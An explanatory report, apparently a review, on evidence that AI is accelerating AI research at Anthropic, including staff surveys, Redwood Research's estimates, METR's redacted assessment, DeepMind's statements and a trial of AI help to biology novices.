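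Some people dismissed the Mythos Preview survey, arguing that surveys are unreliable. A defender asked what evidence would ever persuade them that Anthropic's staff had become much faster. That was a fair question for anyone who would reject a survey whatever it found, but it doesn't make the survey better evidence.

### Redwood Research's calculation

Redwood Research took the 4x claim to mean serial labour acceleration, the factor by which everyone would have to speed up all their work to match the benefit of AI. It guessed that the true figure was about 1.55x.

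Both numbers could have been given in good faith if staff were thinking mainly of the tasks that AI had sped up most. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half on tasks that AI can't speed up. If AI makes her coding four times as fast, the same work takes her 0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5 = 0.625 times as long, an overall speedup of 1.6x. She may still answer "4x" in the week she gets the new model, before she has noticed how much of her time now goes to her other tasks.

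Redwood Research also worked out what a true 4x would do to AI progress:

1. Research depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. Redwood Research assumed that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.
2. With labour at 4x and no extra computing power, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast.
3. About two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from using more computing power to train models. Only the research part speeds up, so AI progress as a whole is 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast.

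That would be close to Anthropic's threshold of 2x. Redwood Research was unsure of the exponent on labour and considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Putting those values into the same formula gives a wide range of answers:

| Exponent on labour | AI progress if staff are 4x as fast | Staff speed-up needed for 2x progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.75x | 5.3x |
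| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x |

Anthropic had estimated that reaching 2x would take a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times what its staff reported. In this formula, that requires an exponent of about 0.25, a little below the lowest value Redwood Research considered. The two organisations therefore disagreed about both how fast Anthropic's staff had become and how much their speed matters. Anthropic's position on the second question was less alarming, since it left the company much further from its threshold.

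With the exponent at 0.55, the guess of 1.55x implies that AI progress was about 18% faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a similar figure in a February 2026 interview, putting the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%. That same month, 16 of his staff reported an average of 2.5x. Amodei's estimate only modestly supports Redwood Research's guess, because he was talking about earlier models and the guess drew partly on conversations with Anthropic employees.

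Redwood Research still regarded careful surveys of staff as one of the best ways to learn about models that aren't public, and asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. It was more interested in employees who understood the different meanings of a speed-up than in a representative sample. Choosing such employees would reduce confusion about the question, but people who think a lot about AI forecasting may also share beliefs about how fast AI ought to be improving. Anthropic later published more about the Mythos Preview survey in the system card for its next model, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

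### A survey meant to rule out danger

Staff surveys can also be wrongly reassuring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with using the survey this way.

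The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as people who thought it was zero. Employees also read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in the company's safety rules. The label above the main question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

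Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become less impressed with the model on reflection. It didn't ask the other eleven whether they had misunderstood. Even if every conversation was fair, checking only the worrying answers could only make the result less worrying. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

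Anthropic had reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of them had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. The company was expected to correct the report.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had the previous time, but it published the answers without doing so.

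METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress without fully replacing any researcher. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction of research, a survey about replacing researchers could miss the speedup.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Outsiders have neither kind of evidence when a company keeps a model to itself. METR was also not fully independent of Anthropic when it wrote the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

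In July, Kwa tried to estimate the speed-up from Anthropic's records instead of its employees' opinions. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. But he assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

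### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then saw much more information from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's public evidence comes from the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. If the score's annual rise went from 10 points to 19, the new pace would be 1.9 times the old one.

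| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

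METR offered two explanations for the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and the 1.9x figure less trustworthy. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.9x figure more trustworthy.

METR was confident that the acceleration had not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) rightly calls this estimate tentative in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

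Anthropic's employees didn't agree on the cause either. One told METR that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could describe changes in their own work, but neither had seen what the company would have achieved that year without AI, or without the new staff.

In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's formula, with its middle exponent, allows a rough comparison between the polls and METR's estimate. If everyone really worked 12 times as fast at everything, AI progress would be about 2.9 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone makes progress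 1.8 times as fast, which would require staff to work about four times as fast.

On this rough calculation, the polls were too high by a factor of about three. But the formula's exponent is a guess, and using 1.3x or 3x instead of METR's central estimate would replace the figure of four with one between about two and nine. The benchmark scores may also have risen faster than AI abilities in general.

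### What access added

Access to unreleased models changed the evidence most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The scores of later internal models made a lasting change of pace more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. METR could also date models by when most employees received them, even if the public never did.

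METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it might plausibly have exceeded that. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97x acceleration.

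Anthropic had some grounds for its public wording, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But "not yet" sounds much more definite than a figure of 1.97x justifies. METR concluded that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

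Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Whether it had depends partly on how much of the acceleration counts. METR's central guesses put the part due to AI at about 1.8x, slightly below 2x, and both guesses are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

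METR's assessment also tested outsiders' scepticism. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and argued that people with inside information had been warning of rapid progress for some time and should have been believed more. If METR is right, those insiders judged the direction of change better than the sceptics did. But their warnings don't show that the 12x figure is accurate, and the bottom of METR's range matches the top of Greenblatt's.

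### What readers still cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

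Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models are valuable to its rivals. But a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing details, and readers can't tell the difference. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

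The redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to assess than others. Readers can argue about the 1.9x figure because METR described how it varied with the assumptions. It is much harder to assess METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. The share due to AI is also harder to assess, because some of the evidence METR used to compare explanations is redacted.

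METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous even after seeing it, so publishing everything would not have settled the matter. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. The newest models also do so well on many of the benchmarks that few hard tasks are left to tell them apart.

Readers therefore have to rely on the judgement of METR, which has interests of its own. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic had agreed to a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but dropped the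 check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR's record makes it unlikely that it simply repeated what Anthropic's staff believed. It had reported a slowdown when most people expected AI to help, and it had criticised Anthropic's staff survey only months before. The record is weaker evidence that METR got the exact size of the acceleration right, because an honest evaluator can still misjudge ambiguous data.

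### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate.

The News International then reported an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

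These accounts are compatible if progress would have slowed without AI. If improvements become harder to find every year and AI speeds researchers up enough to compensate, the index would rise steadily and AI would still be responsible for a large part of the rise. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking imprecisely. Neither a steady trend nor an accelerating one shows what would have happened without AI.

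DeepMind's October report is a useful counterweight to Anthropic's figures because DeepmMind had a commercial incentive to boast and the report did not do so. But the report also suited DeepMind's interests if the company preferred not to seem close to losing control of its technology. Because the index is internal, outsiders would need access like METR's at Anthropic to find out whether the two companies really differ or only measure progress differently.

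### A trial in biology

In biology, researchers have tested one part of the experts' concern with a trial. AI companies worry that their models could help people make biological weapons. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but said its judgement in this area was much less clear than for previous models.

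In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They tested whether help from mid-2025 AI models made the novices more likely to complete a core set of biology tasks, and found no significant difference.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgement. The trial measured how much older models helped novices, whereas Anthropic was judging what a much newer model could do for people with money and expertise. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't help novices very much more with these tasks, but a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit. Newer models could help novices more, and experts may gain in ways the trial did not test.
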